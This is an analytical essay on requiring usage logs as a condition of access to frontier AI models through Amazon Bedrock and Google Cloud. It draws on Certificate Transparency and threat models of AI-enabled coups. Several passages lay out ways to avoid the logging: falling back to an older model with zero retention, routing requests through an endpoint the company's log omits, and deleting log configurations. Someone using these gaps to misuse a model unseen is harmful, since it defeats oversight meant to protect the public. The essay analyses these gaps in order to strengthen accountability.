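# Making usage logs a condition of cloud access to frontier AI models

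## Why a log needs someone who refuses, and where cloud hosts stand

A usage log records who sent which request to which AI model, when, and what the model returned. An organisation that wants to use a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) can send requests to the model's developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or become a customer of a host, a company whose data centres run models for others. The largest hosts are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers. A host could make logging a condition of access and refuse any request that leaves no record. Since June 2026, Amazon and Google have applied a limited version of this rule, requiring customers to accept storage of prompts and outputs for up to 30 days before they can use some models.

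Logging deters hidden misuse only where unlogged use is hard to get. Someone who plans to abuse a model and knows that one route is logged will look for another that isn't. If such a route is easy to find, the log will mostly contain requests from people who had nothing to hide. Logging therefore needs a second party who refuses to proceed without a record and whom the would-be abuser cannot simply overrule.

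Some of the people who could do the most damage with AI have authority over the systems that would record their use of it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to seize power with advanced AI. Coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom may refuse or talk, and AI systems could replace them. Exclusive access to those systems is one risk factor. A chief executive "could demand unrestricted access without monitoring", citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond what existed in April 2025. Forethought recommends that developers log their internal use and review it for patterns, since some misuse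 may be visible only across many sessions. It also suggests limiting models without safety guardrails to interfaces that record what users do. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, and puts more hope in those that no single party can remove.

The web already has a log backed by a party that refuses. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities issue these certificates and can mistakenly issue one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency is a system for exposing such errors. In the process that transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes, the authority first sends a preliminary version of the certificate to public logs, which accept new entries but allow no deletions or changes. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which serves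 as a promise to include the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority adds the timestamps to the finished certificate. Anyone can then run a monitor, a server that reads the logs and alerts site owners when a certificate for their domain appears.

Authorities comply because browsers require proof of logging. Chrome rejects a certificate without that proof and blocks the connection, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, and nearly every authority now supplies it by default. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* dates Chrome's general rule to certificates issued after 30 April 2018 and lists a similar requirement from Apple. Firefox began blocking connections without sufficient proof on desktop computers in February 2025, according to Keeler's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Chrome's rule covers only the authorities that browsers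 trust by default, so a company that runs its own authority for internal sites is exempt. The logs help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) dates the first notifications to the few days before its publication on 4 September 2025.

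A certificate is worthless until a stranger's browser accepts it, so the browser can first check that it was logged. AI output, such as a plan for evading a court order or working attack code, is useful as soon as its reader has it. Nobody who receives it later needs proof that the request was logged, and the person who asked may have every reason to show the output to no one. Any refusal therefore has to come before the model's answer reaches that person. The log also has to be more confidential than a certificate log. Chrome offers no way to hide the domain names in publicly trusted certificates, because the scheme is meant to be open, but prompts can contain trade secrets or medical records, so a log of them can't be public.

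### Hosts as the party that refuses

Every request runs on a machine that somebody operates. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that companies supplying computing power for AI could act as intermediaries for regulators, much as airlines already keep records on passengers, verify identities and deny boarding. They proposed four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting service. They rated record keeping and cutting off an account "highly feasible", since providers already do both. They judged it impossible at the time to verify the details of a customer's code or data without looking directly at confidential material. Their proposal was aimed at companies that rent out hardware and left services with ready-made models out of scope, though they added that the same roles could help there.

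*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the idea to individual requests. The main compute thresholds for AI apply to training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order that is no longer in force set one at 10²⁶. Neither threshold imposes duties on the use of the finished model. A host's duties are harder to apply to use than to training, because customers who train large models are few and easy to identify, while requests are numerous and often come from other programs. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling requests and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products.

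None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. This is a serious limit because heads of state are on Forethought's list. A host could more plausibly check officials who have to buy access from someone else.

### Four ways to run a frontier model

How much a host can do depends on who operates the model, and the name on the customer's bill does not reliably show who that is.

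In a managed model service, the host operates everything and the customer only sends requests. Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, works this way. Model developers cannot access the accounts in which Amazon runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Microsoft likewise operates OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, according to InfoQ (2026). The host can see and refuse requests, and the developer depends on it to do both.

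Other services are sold under a host's name but run by the developer. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates its Claude models and processes the prompts, while Amazon supplies login, access control and billing. AWS tells customers that this processing happens outside the AWS boundary. Microsoft sells Claude on similar terms through Foundry, its model catalogue, and names Anthropic as both operator and data processor. Some Claude models can run there on Azure hardware, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the Fable and Mythos models as available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Prompts to Claude Fable 5.2 therefore go to Amazon if the customer buys the model on Bedrock, and to Anthropic if the customer buys it through Microsoft. When the developer operates the service, it sees each request and can refuse it, while the host knows who the customer is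 and what they owe, and can act on their account.

When a host rents out compute, it can see and do even less. The tenant leases machines and installs its own software, which may include a frontier model. AWS says that no person or system can log in to its Nitro servers or read a tenant's memory, and that even its most privileged staff cannot get around this. Heim and colleagues list billing data, power consumption and network traffic as what a host can observe from outside. These are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale use and to estimate the amount of computation, but they do not reveal what anyone asked. Only the tenant can see or refuse a request, while the host can only restrict the tenant's machines or close its account.

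A developer may also run models on its own machines, where its staff can use unreleased models. Nobody outside the company can see or refuse a request unless the company gives them access. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover this case too, so that an AI company could not avoid them by labelling its computing as internal.

### Three things a host might demand

Even if the host operates the model, a demand for "logging" could mean quite different things. The easiest demand to meet is for the customer's permission to store records, which the host checks before running the model. On Bedrock, for example, requests to Claude Fable models currently fail unless the customer's settings allow retention and human review, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Checking a setting would not catch a record that the host then failed to write, or wrote and later deleted.

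A stricter host would withhold each answer until it had a receipt proving that a log entry was stored. The signed timestamp in Certificate Transparency comes close to such a receipt, but it proves only a promise to store the entry. A receipt ties one answer to one entry, so its holder can later show that the entry should be in the log. Receipts don't help find requests that never produced one.

The most demanding condition is proof that nothing was left out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity (nobody has tampered with the entries) from its completeness (every event has an entry). Signatures protect existing entries but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so checking for gaps requires a second record kept by someone else. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm's AI agent sends emails and keeps its own log, and every external email must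 also pass through a mail gateway that logs deliveries. Comparing the two logs would expose an email that the agent sent but did not record, though a perfect match would not rule out an email missing from both.

For model use, the obvious second record is a count of requests or processing time made by someone other than the log's keeper. Hosts already meter usage for billing, and Heim and colleagues thought such data very hard for customers to falsify. A host could use it to check a developer's log only if the host did its own counting, because billing figures taken from the developer would not be independent of the log.

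Record-keeping laws do not determine which of these conditions should apply. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, with the first duties taking effect in December 2027. But as Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

Browsers get much of the benefit of a complete log just by requiring receipts. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but Chrome will not accept it, so this does Chrome's users little harm. A host could get a similar effect for requests to its own managed service by demanding a receipt for every answer. That requirement would not cover requests to a rival host or machines on which a tenant runs the model.

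### Five questions for each case

Whoever sets a condition can usually drop it, and may not be the company that applies it. On Bedrock, for example, Anthropic requires the human review and Amazon blocks the requests.

Who refuses? A browser maker loses little by rejecting a bad certificate, whereas a host that turns away a customer gives up a sale.

The condition might apply to every customer or only to those who want one particular model, and it may or may not apply to the developer's own staff.

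Anyone can query a certificate log, but with stored prompts, perhaps only the host can tell whether an entry is still there.

Chrome's exemption for private certificate authorities is fairly harmless, because outsiders' browsers do not trust their certificates anyway. But an exemption for heads of state or for a developer's executives would cover the people Forethought is most worried about.

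## Amazon Bedrock: no stored prompts, no access to Claude Fable

Until June 2026, a company that used Claude through Bedrock could count on its prompts and outputs staying inside Amazon's cloud, where Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* says this guarantee got Bedrock through procurement and legal review. AWS's service terms of 1 June did allow Bedrock to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for violations of AWS's or a developer's rules, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Those terms did not mention sending the stored material to the developer.

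### How the condition changed between June and September

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit its help in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks those limits, and only a small group of vetted customers can use it. To run either model on Bedrock, customers first had to change a new setting, the data retention mode, to `provider_data_share`, which gave AWS permission to keep their prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic.

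In its launch post, AWS told customers that Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic, as well as human review, and that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The stated purpose was to detect patterns of misuse that are not visible in a single exchange. Anthropic would require the same for future models of similar or higher capability. A software release from AWS (2026) added the commands for reading and changing an account's setting on the same day, so customers had no time to prepare. AWS also amended its terms that day to require customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content and "associated metadata" to Anthropic.

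It was unclear where the retained data would be stored. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris pointed out that an Anthropic support article contradicted the launch post by placing the data in the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought the two statements could both be true if the data stayed at AWS and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there, but neither company had said so in writing.

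Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request, after a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned with the same condition. The Japanese IT company Classmethod tested it on 5 July and found that it still accepted only the `provider_data_share` mode (*I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, 2026).

By 1 September, AWS had introduced a replacement mode, `aws_review`, under which AWS stores the prompts and outputs, its own staff may review them, and Anthropic receives nothing. AWS removed the clause on transferring content to Anthropic from its terms between 20 August and 1 September, according to a second comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). Fable 5.1, which AWS said requires `aws_review`, became available on Bedrock on 1 September. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes switching an account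 from the old mode to the new one and then getting an answer from the model.

The old mode still works, though AWS now labels it "legacy" and says that it does not share content with developers "today". Customers who never changed the setting can keep using Fable, but they have left in place a permission that AWS could use if it started sharing again. AWS would presumably have to restore the clause in its terms first.

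### How Bedrock decides whether to run a model

Before running a model, Bedrock compares what the customer permits with what the model requires. The customer's permission is one of four modes, which AWS ranks from least to most permissive: `none`, `default`, `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`. A fifth value, `inherit`, leaves the decision to a broader setting.

Customers can set a mode for a whole account or for a single project. Bedrock checks the project first, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value that isn't `inherit`. For example, a project set to `inherit` in an account set to `none` uses `none`. New accounts and projects start at `inherit`.

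Each model has an `allowed_modes` list, which contains the least permissive mode allowed for that model and every more permissive mode. The list for Fable 5.2, the latest version, contains only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`, while the list for Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, contains all four modes. The table shows the outcome for each combination, excluding customers with an exemption.

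| Effective mode | What the customer permits | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | No storage | Refused | Runs, nothing stored |
| `default` | Storage by AWS if the model's policy calls for it, without human review | Refused | Runs, nothing stored |
| `aws_review` | Storage and human review by AWS | Runs, stored for up to 30 days | Runs, nothing stored |
| `provider_data_share` | Formerly sharing with the developer, now the same in practice as `aws_review` | Runs, stored for up to 30 days | Runs, nothing stored |

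Bedrock refuses access differently at each of its two endpoints, the web addresses to which customers' software sends requests. On `bedrock-runtime`, the request fails with a `ValidationException` error. On `bedrock-mantle`, the catalogue lists the model as "unavailable" and gives the customer's retention mode as the reason.

Some customers were refused access even though they thought they had consented. In the forum post *Fable-5 via AWS Bedrock*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported turning on data sharing and still getting an error that the mode "default" was not available for the model. Classmethod's July test suggests one way this can happen. The company had given permission for one endpoint on 9 June, but almost four weeks later the other was still at `inherit`, because AWS managed the two settings separately. The setting also applies to only one Region (one of AWS's geographic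 groups of data centres), so a customer who consents in Virginia must consent separately in Stockholm. This is inconvenient for customers, but it means that Fable does not run without a recorded permission.

### A company that allows no storage

Suppose a company forbids anyone to store its prompts. Its security team adopts AWS's sample rule, which blocks anyone in the organisation from choosing a data retention mode other than `none`. The rule doesn't change existing settings, so the team also has to set each account to `none`. Automating this takes little effort, and AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock zero data retention across all accounts in your organization* (2026) puts the cost for 75 accounts at $4.50 a month.

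An engineer at the company now sends a request to Fable 5.2 through `bedrock-runtime`. These requests do not belong to projects, so Bedrock uses the account setting, which is `none`. The lowest mode on Fable's list is `aws_review`, which ranks above `none`, so Bedrock returns the error. The engineer could try to raise the account's mode to `aws_review`, but the company's own rule would block the change.

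The engineer then sends the same request to Opus 4.8. The effective mode is still `none`, but this model's list includes `none`, so Bedrock runs the request and stores nothing.

If the company decides it wants Fable, it can exempt one project on the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint and set that project to `aws_review`. AWS will then store the project's Fable traffic but not its Opus traffic, because a more permissive setting never causes AWS to store more than the model requires. AWS publishes a second sample rule for organisations that accept storage but not human review, but Fable remains unavailable under that rule too.

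The company might also have lost access to Opus in June, when AWS listed only `default` and `provider_data_share` for Opus 4.8, without `none`. Taken literally, that list would have shut out every customer that had chosen zero retention, even though AWS promised on the same page that nothing had changed for older models. The current list no longer contradicts that promise.

A company that refuses storage therefore loses access to the Fable models but can still use Opus 4.8, a capable older model. So can someone with bad intentions, and if Opus 4.8 is good enough for their purpose, they can use it on Bedrock without leaving AWS a copy of their prompts.

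### What AWS keeps

AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it after the model answers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags an exchange, AWS staff may read it. AWS's data retention page also lists Fable 5.2, and its wording allows for review of any request. For all OpenAI models on Bedrock except four whose weights anyone can download, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days.

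Whether AWS keeps all traffic or only what a classifier flags matters for the kind of misuse that Forethought describes. Suppose an official asks for a summary of officers' career histories on Monday and for a plan to replace the disloyal ones on Friday. The first request looks like routine personnel work until the second shows what it was for. If AWS keeps only flagged traffic, it probably has no record of Monday's request by then, whereas a reviewer with complete logs can connect the two.

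But that is possible for only a month. Plans to seize power can take much longer, and the earliest records would then be gone before the last steps. The words "up to" also set a maximum but no minimum, so AWS could delete a record after two days without breaking its published terms.

Fable's safeguards block some requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, and Opus 4.8 can answer them instead. According to AWS's documentation in June, those answers followed the rules for Opus, so AWS did not retain them. Fable's stored traffic would have lacked the answers to some of the requests that reviewers would most want to examine. The current page no longer includes this passage, but Opus 4.8 still allows zero retention.

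If AWS finds signs of abuse, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not reply. This is a reasonable response to a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it is much weaker against abuse by someone who runs the organisation, because the email goes to an address the organisation controls.

The condition has applied to each later version of Fable. AWS now calls them Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models with extra rules on retention, safety review and access. These rules apply wherever the models are available, according to an AWS notice (2026). The current list of models that require `aws_review` includes Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Mythos 5 was on the equivalent list in June but is not on the current one, although a successor, Mythos 5.1, is available to a limited group of customers.

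In a second notice, AWS (2026) extends Fable 5.1 to GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for US government agencies and companies in regulated industries, and repeats the Covered Model terms. Under those terms, an American official who buys Fable 5.1 through GovCloud has to accept the same storage as a private company, unless their agency has been granted an exemption. This is the closest the Bedrock condition comes to covering the officials on Forethought's list.

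The location of a stored record depends on where Bedrock processes the request, which may not be where the customer sent it. Classmethod found that Fable 5.1 had no option for processing within a single Region, so customers had to choose between a group of American Regions and a worldwide pool. With the worldwide pool, the record may be stored in another country, which could affect which countries' courts can demand it.

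### Anthropic's condition, enforced by Amazon

Anthropic set the condition and has also had a say in who is exempt from it. In an earlier version of its documentation, AWS described eligibility for zero retention on Claude models as "managed by Anthropic". In the current version, AWS directs customers to their AWS account team instead and reserves zero retention for those who qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

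AWS enforces Anthropic's requirement, unlike a browser maker, which enforces its own rule. Nothing in AWS's documentation suggests that it would keep refusing unlogged requests if Anthropic dropped the requirement. AWS hosts many other models and requires no human review for most of them.

The September change shows how much influence a host has under this arrangement. AWS took over the storage and review, which benefited customers who did not want Anthropic to read their prompts. Anthropic still requires that traffic be stored for up to 30 days and that people be allowed to look at it. But Anthropic no longer receives the content, so it must rely on AWS to enforce its rule.

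Lifting the condition for a chosen customer is technically simple. When AWS approves an account for zero retention on a particular model, `none` appears in that model's `allowed_modes` for that account, and Bedrock accepts requests it previously refused, without storing anything. AWS decides account by account and model by model, in coordination with the developer, and does not publish a list of approved accounts. If a powerful person demanded unmonitored access, as Forethought feared, granting it on Bedrock would take the agreement of two companies and a small change to one account. Requiring two companies to agree is a better safeguard than requiring one, but outsiders would see no sign if it failed.

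### What the software tests

Bedrock checks only the customer's setting. AWS's documentation doesn't describe a later step in which Bedrock confirms that it has written a record, or withholds the answer until it has.

AWS can change how it handles a customer's data while the customer's setting stays the same. In July, customers with the `provider_data_share` setting could use Fable 5, and AWS's terms provided for sending their content to Anthropic. Since September, customers with this setting can still use Fable 5, but their content stays with AWS. The check gives the same result in both cases. AWS describes the old mode as granting "a permission that is not exercised". The customer's setting also has no effect on whether AWS stores Opus traffic, so a mode of `aws_review` shows only that the customer would allow storage.

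AWS also doesn't give customers a receipt for stored exchanges. Classmethod published the full reply to its first request to Fable 5.1 in September. It contained the model's text, the reason the model stopped, counts of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and the time taken. Nothing in it would help a customer prove later that AWS had stored the exchange or promised to.

AWS holds and processes the records and does not pass them to developers. It does not describe any way to inspect or retrieve Fable records. For one of Bedrock's interfaces, AWS states that data kept for safety review "is not retrievable by the customer", although Fable did not support that interface when Classmethod tried it in July. A regulator or court could presumably order AWS to produce the records it has, but would then have to rely on AWS's assurance that none were missing.

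Even changes to the setting were hard to track at first. CloudTrail, AWS's audit trail, records administrative actions in customers' accounts. Farris found that changes made through `bedrock-mantle` appeared there under a different label from the rest of Bedrock, so existing alarms would miss them. AWS's list of documented events omitted the command that changes the mode for a whole account, so he advised customers to test whether CloudTrail recorded it.

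### The customer's own log

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that Bedrock also offers, which copies requests and answers into the customer's storage, where the customer can read them. This log is unrelated to the retention condition, and a model will run whether or not the customer turns it on.

In some respects this log is closer to a proper usage log than what AWS documents about its own store. Each entry records the time, account, Region, model and identity of the person or program that made the request, along with the full input and output and their token counts. Bedrock fills in every field except optional labels that the caller can add. AWS mentions only inputs and outputs when it describes the records it keeps under the retention condition.

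The customer's log is weak because the customer controls it. Logging is off by default, and someone with the right permissions can turn it off again by deleting its configuration, or delete old entries from the customer's storage. The log also covers only one of the two endpoints. It currently omits requests sent through `bedrock-mantle`, where Fable is available, including in GovCloud. An employee could therefore keep a request to Fable out of the company's log by using that endpoint. Under its published terms, AWS would still store the request, because its own retention applies to both endpoints.

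A company could look for such gaps by comparing its log with its bill. If AWS charged for more tokens than the log contains, someone has been using the other endpoint or removing entries. The bill is a useful second record of the kind Zhao recommends, because AWS compiles it and the company's staff can't edit it. But someone with authority in the company has to want the comparison made, and an agency head or chief executive who was misusing the model could tell the staff not to make it.

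## Google Cloud: a contract that makes logging the price of access

Anthropic's retention rule also applies on Google Cloud, where customers use Claude through a service that Google renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026. They must accept a contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, whereas customers on Bedrock change a setting. The addendum amends a customer's existing agreement with Google and takes precedence where the two conflict.

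By 27 May 2026, Google had a version of its logging terms in place that let Google Cloud keep prompts and outputs for up to 60 days. Fable 5 went on general sale on Google Cloud two weeks later, as Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google vice-president, announced in *Claude Fable 5*. By 30 July, Google had cut the limit to 30 days, the period Anthropic requires, and had added an exception for customers with whom it has "otherwise agreed in writing".

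### What the customer accepts

Google calls the models that require this acceptance "Advanced AI" and decides which models qualify. It lists them in its documentation, so it can add more without customers signing a new contract. Google must give customers who have already accepted 30 days' notice before it adds a model that is already generally available. It doesn't have to give notice for new models, such as Fable 5, which was new in June.

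By accepting the contract, the customer lets Google store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. The customer's administrators control the account, but an executive who wanted to erase the copy outside it would presumably need Google's help.

During those 30 days, Google may scan the material with automated tools and, "as necessary", have authorised staff read it. It may also combine data, but only to look for breaches of its usage policies and contract terms. How Google words and interprets its policies determines whether a request that helps an official sideline a court is a breach. Google still promises not to train models on customers' data without their permission.

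The customer also instructs Google to delete the data automatically once Google has finished processing it for this purpose, so 30 days is a maximum, as on Bedrock. Google's general data-processing terms allow it up to 180 days to carry out a deletion, but it is unclear whether that allowance applies here, because the Addendum takes precedence.

Some customers buy Google's services from a reseller and never accept Google's terms, which could have been an easy way to avoid the logging. The Addendum binds the reseller as if it were the customer and requires it to put equivalent obligations into its contracts with these buyers. Those contracts must also make Google a third-party beneficiary, which lets Google enforce them without having signed them, for example against a buyer whose breach the reseller ignores. In July 2026, Google Cloud also added a clarification about abuse by such buyers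 to its general reseller terms.

The terms do less to identify people who use Fable through a company's app. Google stores what these users type, but it may know only which company's project sent it.

The agreement lasts as long as the project does. A customer can stop using the models at any time, but the Addendum has no clause letting it withdraw consent and keep using them.

### Why Google calls logging the customer's own instruction

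Under the Addendum, acceptance "constitutes Customer's instruction to Google" to store the data. Although Google is the one demanding storage, it needs this instruction because keeping Fable traffic for 30 days without it would break Google Cloud's ordinary service terms. Those terms promise that, without the customer's "prior permission or instruction", Google will not keep prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it needs to produce an answer, and will not keep outputs there at all.

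The instruction also applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions". As late as August 2026, customers could use a form to ask Google not to store their prompts for abuse monitoring. Without the quoted wording, a customer whose request Google had approved could argue that the old opt-out still covered Fable.

The wording also matters under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, who work for them and may generally act only on their documented instructions. A processor that decides the purposes itself counts as a controller for that processing and needs its own legal basis. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google is a processor and promises to follow the customer's instructions. If storing prompts for 30 days is one of those instructions,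 Google can do it and remain a processor. The customer then has most of the duties, such as having a lawful reason for the storage and informing the people whose data appears in the prompts.

Some customers are processors themselves. A payroll company that puts its clients' staff records into Fable has to warrant to Google that those clients have authorised the instruction. It may therefore have to ask every client for authorisation before accepting the Addendum.

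Whether the processor label would survive a legal challenge is debatable. Google wrote the instruction, chose its purpose and turns away customers who won't give it, and the classification under European law depends on who actually makes the decisions. But processors often write the standard terms for their services, and a customer who dislikes Google's can choose another model. Google's position is probably stronger when it monitors its own service than it would be if it passed prompts to a developer for the developer's own purposes.

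US law is less of an obstacle to a host that wants to read prompts, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly restricts disclosure. A company that offers communication or remote computing services to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions that include consent. The Act also bans unauthorised access to stored communications, but it exempts access that the provider authorises. It is not certain that the Act covers prompts to an AI model. If it does, Google could read prompts on its own systems but would want the customer's consent before sending them to Anthropic.

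Under this wording, Google arguably owes each customer a duty to store the prompts, because it has promised to carry out its customers' instructions. But it would be up to the customer to complain if Google didn't store them, and a customer who was misusing the model would have no reason to.

### Who can accept, and who can stop them

Customers must accept the Addendum in Model Garden, Google's catalogue of models, before they can enable an Advanced AI model. They accept it once for each project, the unit into which they divide their work on Google Cloud. The person who accepts needs the `aiplatform.consents.update` permission, which comes with the administrator role for the AI platform, and must confirm that they have the authority to bind their organisation.

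Google's software can check whether someone has the permission, but it has no obvious way to check whether they have the authority to sign contracts. An engineer may have the administrator role for a project without that authority. An organisation that wants its lawyers to decide should restrict the permission to a few people or block the models in Model Garden, both of which Google suggests.

Suppose a bank wants to give one research team access to Fable without having prompts stored anywhere else. It can limit the permission to one administrator, who accepts the Addendum for the team's project. Staff on other projects cannot enable Fable there, and nothing changes for the models they already use. This is much like exempting a single project on Bedrock, except that the bank has also made a contractual commitment.

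### Lighter terms for Google's own models

In documentation from late November 2026, Google Cloud describes three levels of monitoring. Every model that Google currently designates as Advanced AI comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. For Google's own models, the rules also depend on the customer's contract. Some customers accept Google's standard terms online, while others, typically large organisations, sign a Google Cloud Master Agreement.

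| | Ordinary Google models | Google Frontier Models | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Google models without a special designation | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Claude Mythos and Fable; OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna |
| What Google logs | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | Prompts and responses, at Google's discretion | All prompts and responses |
| Maximum storage | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
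| Location | The region the customer chose | The customer's own environment | Outside the customer's account |
| Human review under standard terms | Yes, of flagged prompts | Yes, of flagged prompts | Yes |
| Under a Master Agreement | No logging by default | Logging, but no human review by default | Logging and human review |

Advanced AI also includes recent versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic vets customers for cybersecurity work. Customers can use those models for any other purpose without accepting the Addendum.

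The middle level is new. In August, Google Cloud listed neither Google Frontier Models nor any OpenAI models in this documentation. At this level, Google may break the logged text into "anonymized shingles" (short, overlapping runs of words) and analyse usage patterns automatically. The logs can exist for 30 days, but Google describes them as consistent with zero data retention for customers with a Master Agreement because they stay in the customer's environment and no person at Google reads them.

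That would be a serious gap in the case of the official who asks for officers' career histories on Monday and a plan to replace the disloyal ones on Friday. Both requests might be in the log, but if the official's ministry had a Master Agreement, nobody at Google would have the right under these terms to read the log and connect the two requests. Automated analysis might detect something, but Google does not describe what would happen next at this level. The log would also be stored in the ministry's own environment, even though its official was the one misusing the model.

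The standard version of Gemini 4 Argon is not on the list of Frontier Models, so it presumably falls under the ordinary terms. The same ministry could then use it, and by default Google would not log any prompts for abuse monitoring. To use any version of GPT Luna, the ministry would have to accept up to 30 days of storage unless it obtained an exemption.

There are fair reasons for treating the models differently. Anthropic requires retention for its most capable models on every platform, so Google is partly passing on another company's rule. Google may also be trying to monitor its own model without making customers give up the privacy they already had. Anthropic is moving in a similar direction, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The terms for Frontier Models are also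 stricter in one respect than those for ordinary Google models, since they allow Google to log Master Agreement customers' traffic without first suspecting anything.

These reasons explain the middle level better than the treatment of the standard Argon model. Google may consider that model less dangerous than Fable or Astra, but its monitoring documentation gives no threshold or test for designating a model as Frontier or Advanced AI. Google also earns money when a customer who refuses storage chooses Gemini instead of Claude. Without a published test, outsiders cannot tell how much this revenue influences Google's decisions.

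### Whether developers see the prompts

By September, Amazon had stopped sharing Bedrock's Fable traffic with Anthropic. Google Cloud's practice is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers in its setup instructions for Fable 5 to accept the Addendum and then turn on sharing with Anthropic separately for each location where they use the model. Sharing is off by default, and the instructions do not cover what happens if a customer leaves it off.

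Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes sharing logs with the developer's trust and safety team in real time and "in a tamper-proof manner". Administrators can prevent this with an organisation-wide rule or by restricting the relevant permission. Projects behind VPC Service Controls, a Google security perimeter meant to keep data from leaving a customer's cloud, cannot share logs unless the customer asks Google's support staff to allow it.

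Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* fit this account. They allow Anthropic to retain and review customers' traffic on its Covered Models, even when customers use the models through a cloud platform, and they override any zero-retention promise from Anthropic. Customers must also affirm this arrangement to the platform. In an older version, Anthropic assured customers that its technology gave it no access to their content on Google's or Amazon's cloud.

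But an October version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells Google's customers that retained data "stays in GCP", meaning Google Cloud. The status of Fable 5.1 is also unclear. Google Cloud offers it, but its list of models that support log sharing includes only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an earlier preview of Mythos.

OpenAI's position is also unclear. Google's November documentation says that both Google and "Model Providers" use automated tools to analyse Advanced AI logs, whereas the August version mentioned only Google. But the sharing feature doesn't support any OpenAI models. OpenAI's tools might run inside Google's cloud, or Google might have written the November sentence with only Anthropic in mind.

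The most likely explanation for Claude is that Google dropped the sharing requirement beginning with Fable 5.1, as Amazon did, and left the instructions for older models in place. Another possibility is that Anthropic's tools can read the logs without the data leaving Google's cloud. Customers who need to know who will read their prompts should get the answer in writing.

The answer also affects who could check Google's records. If Anthropic received a copy of each exchange as it happened, Google could not later alter or delete its own copy without creating a mismatch. Google does not explain what makes the sharing tamper-proof, but a second copy held by another company would be a safeguard against tampering. It would not reveal an exchange that Google had failed to log, because Anthropic's copy would come from Google. If Google keeps the only copy, customers get more privacy but lose that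 safeguard.

### What a contract adds to a setting

The Addendum covers things that a setting alone leaves open, including what Google promises customers it will do with the data. Google would have to change the Addendum's text to store data for longer or use it for another purpose, and it publishes previous versions. The contract also extends the condition to resellers' customers. Amazon backs its setting with terms of service too, but Google requires someone to explicitly accept these specific terms for each project.

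Google requires customers to accept the contract before they can enable the model, but this does not prove that Google has stored anything. Its documentation describes no later step that would withhold an answer until a log entry exists, and no receipt confirming that an exchange was stored. For OpenAI's models, however, customers can see a console banner confirming that zero retention is active, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

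Customers have some audit rights. They receive security certificates and an outside auditor's annual reports on Google's security measures. Where privacy law requires it, a customer can also send its own auditor to check whether Google has followed the data-processing terms. Google may charge for this and may object to an auditor it considers unqualified or not independent enough. Such an auditor could perhaps look for missing log entries, but the customer would have to commission the audit, and an organisation whose leaders were misusing the model would be unlikely to do so. The Addendum gives no audit rights to a regulator, a court or the people the misuse might harm.

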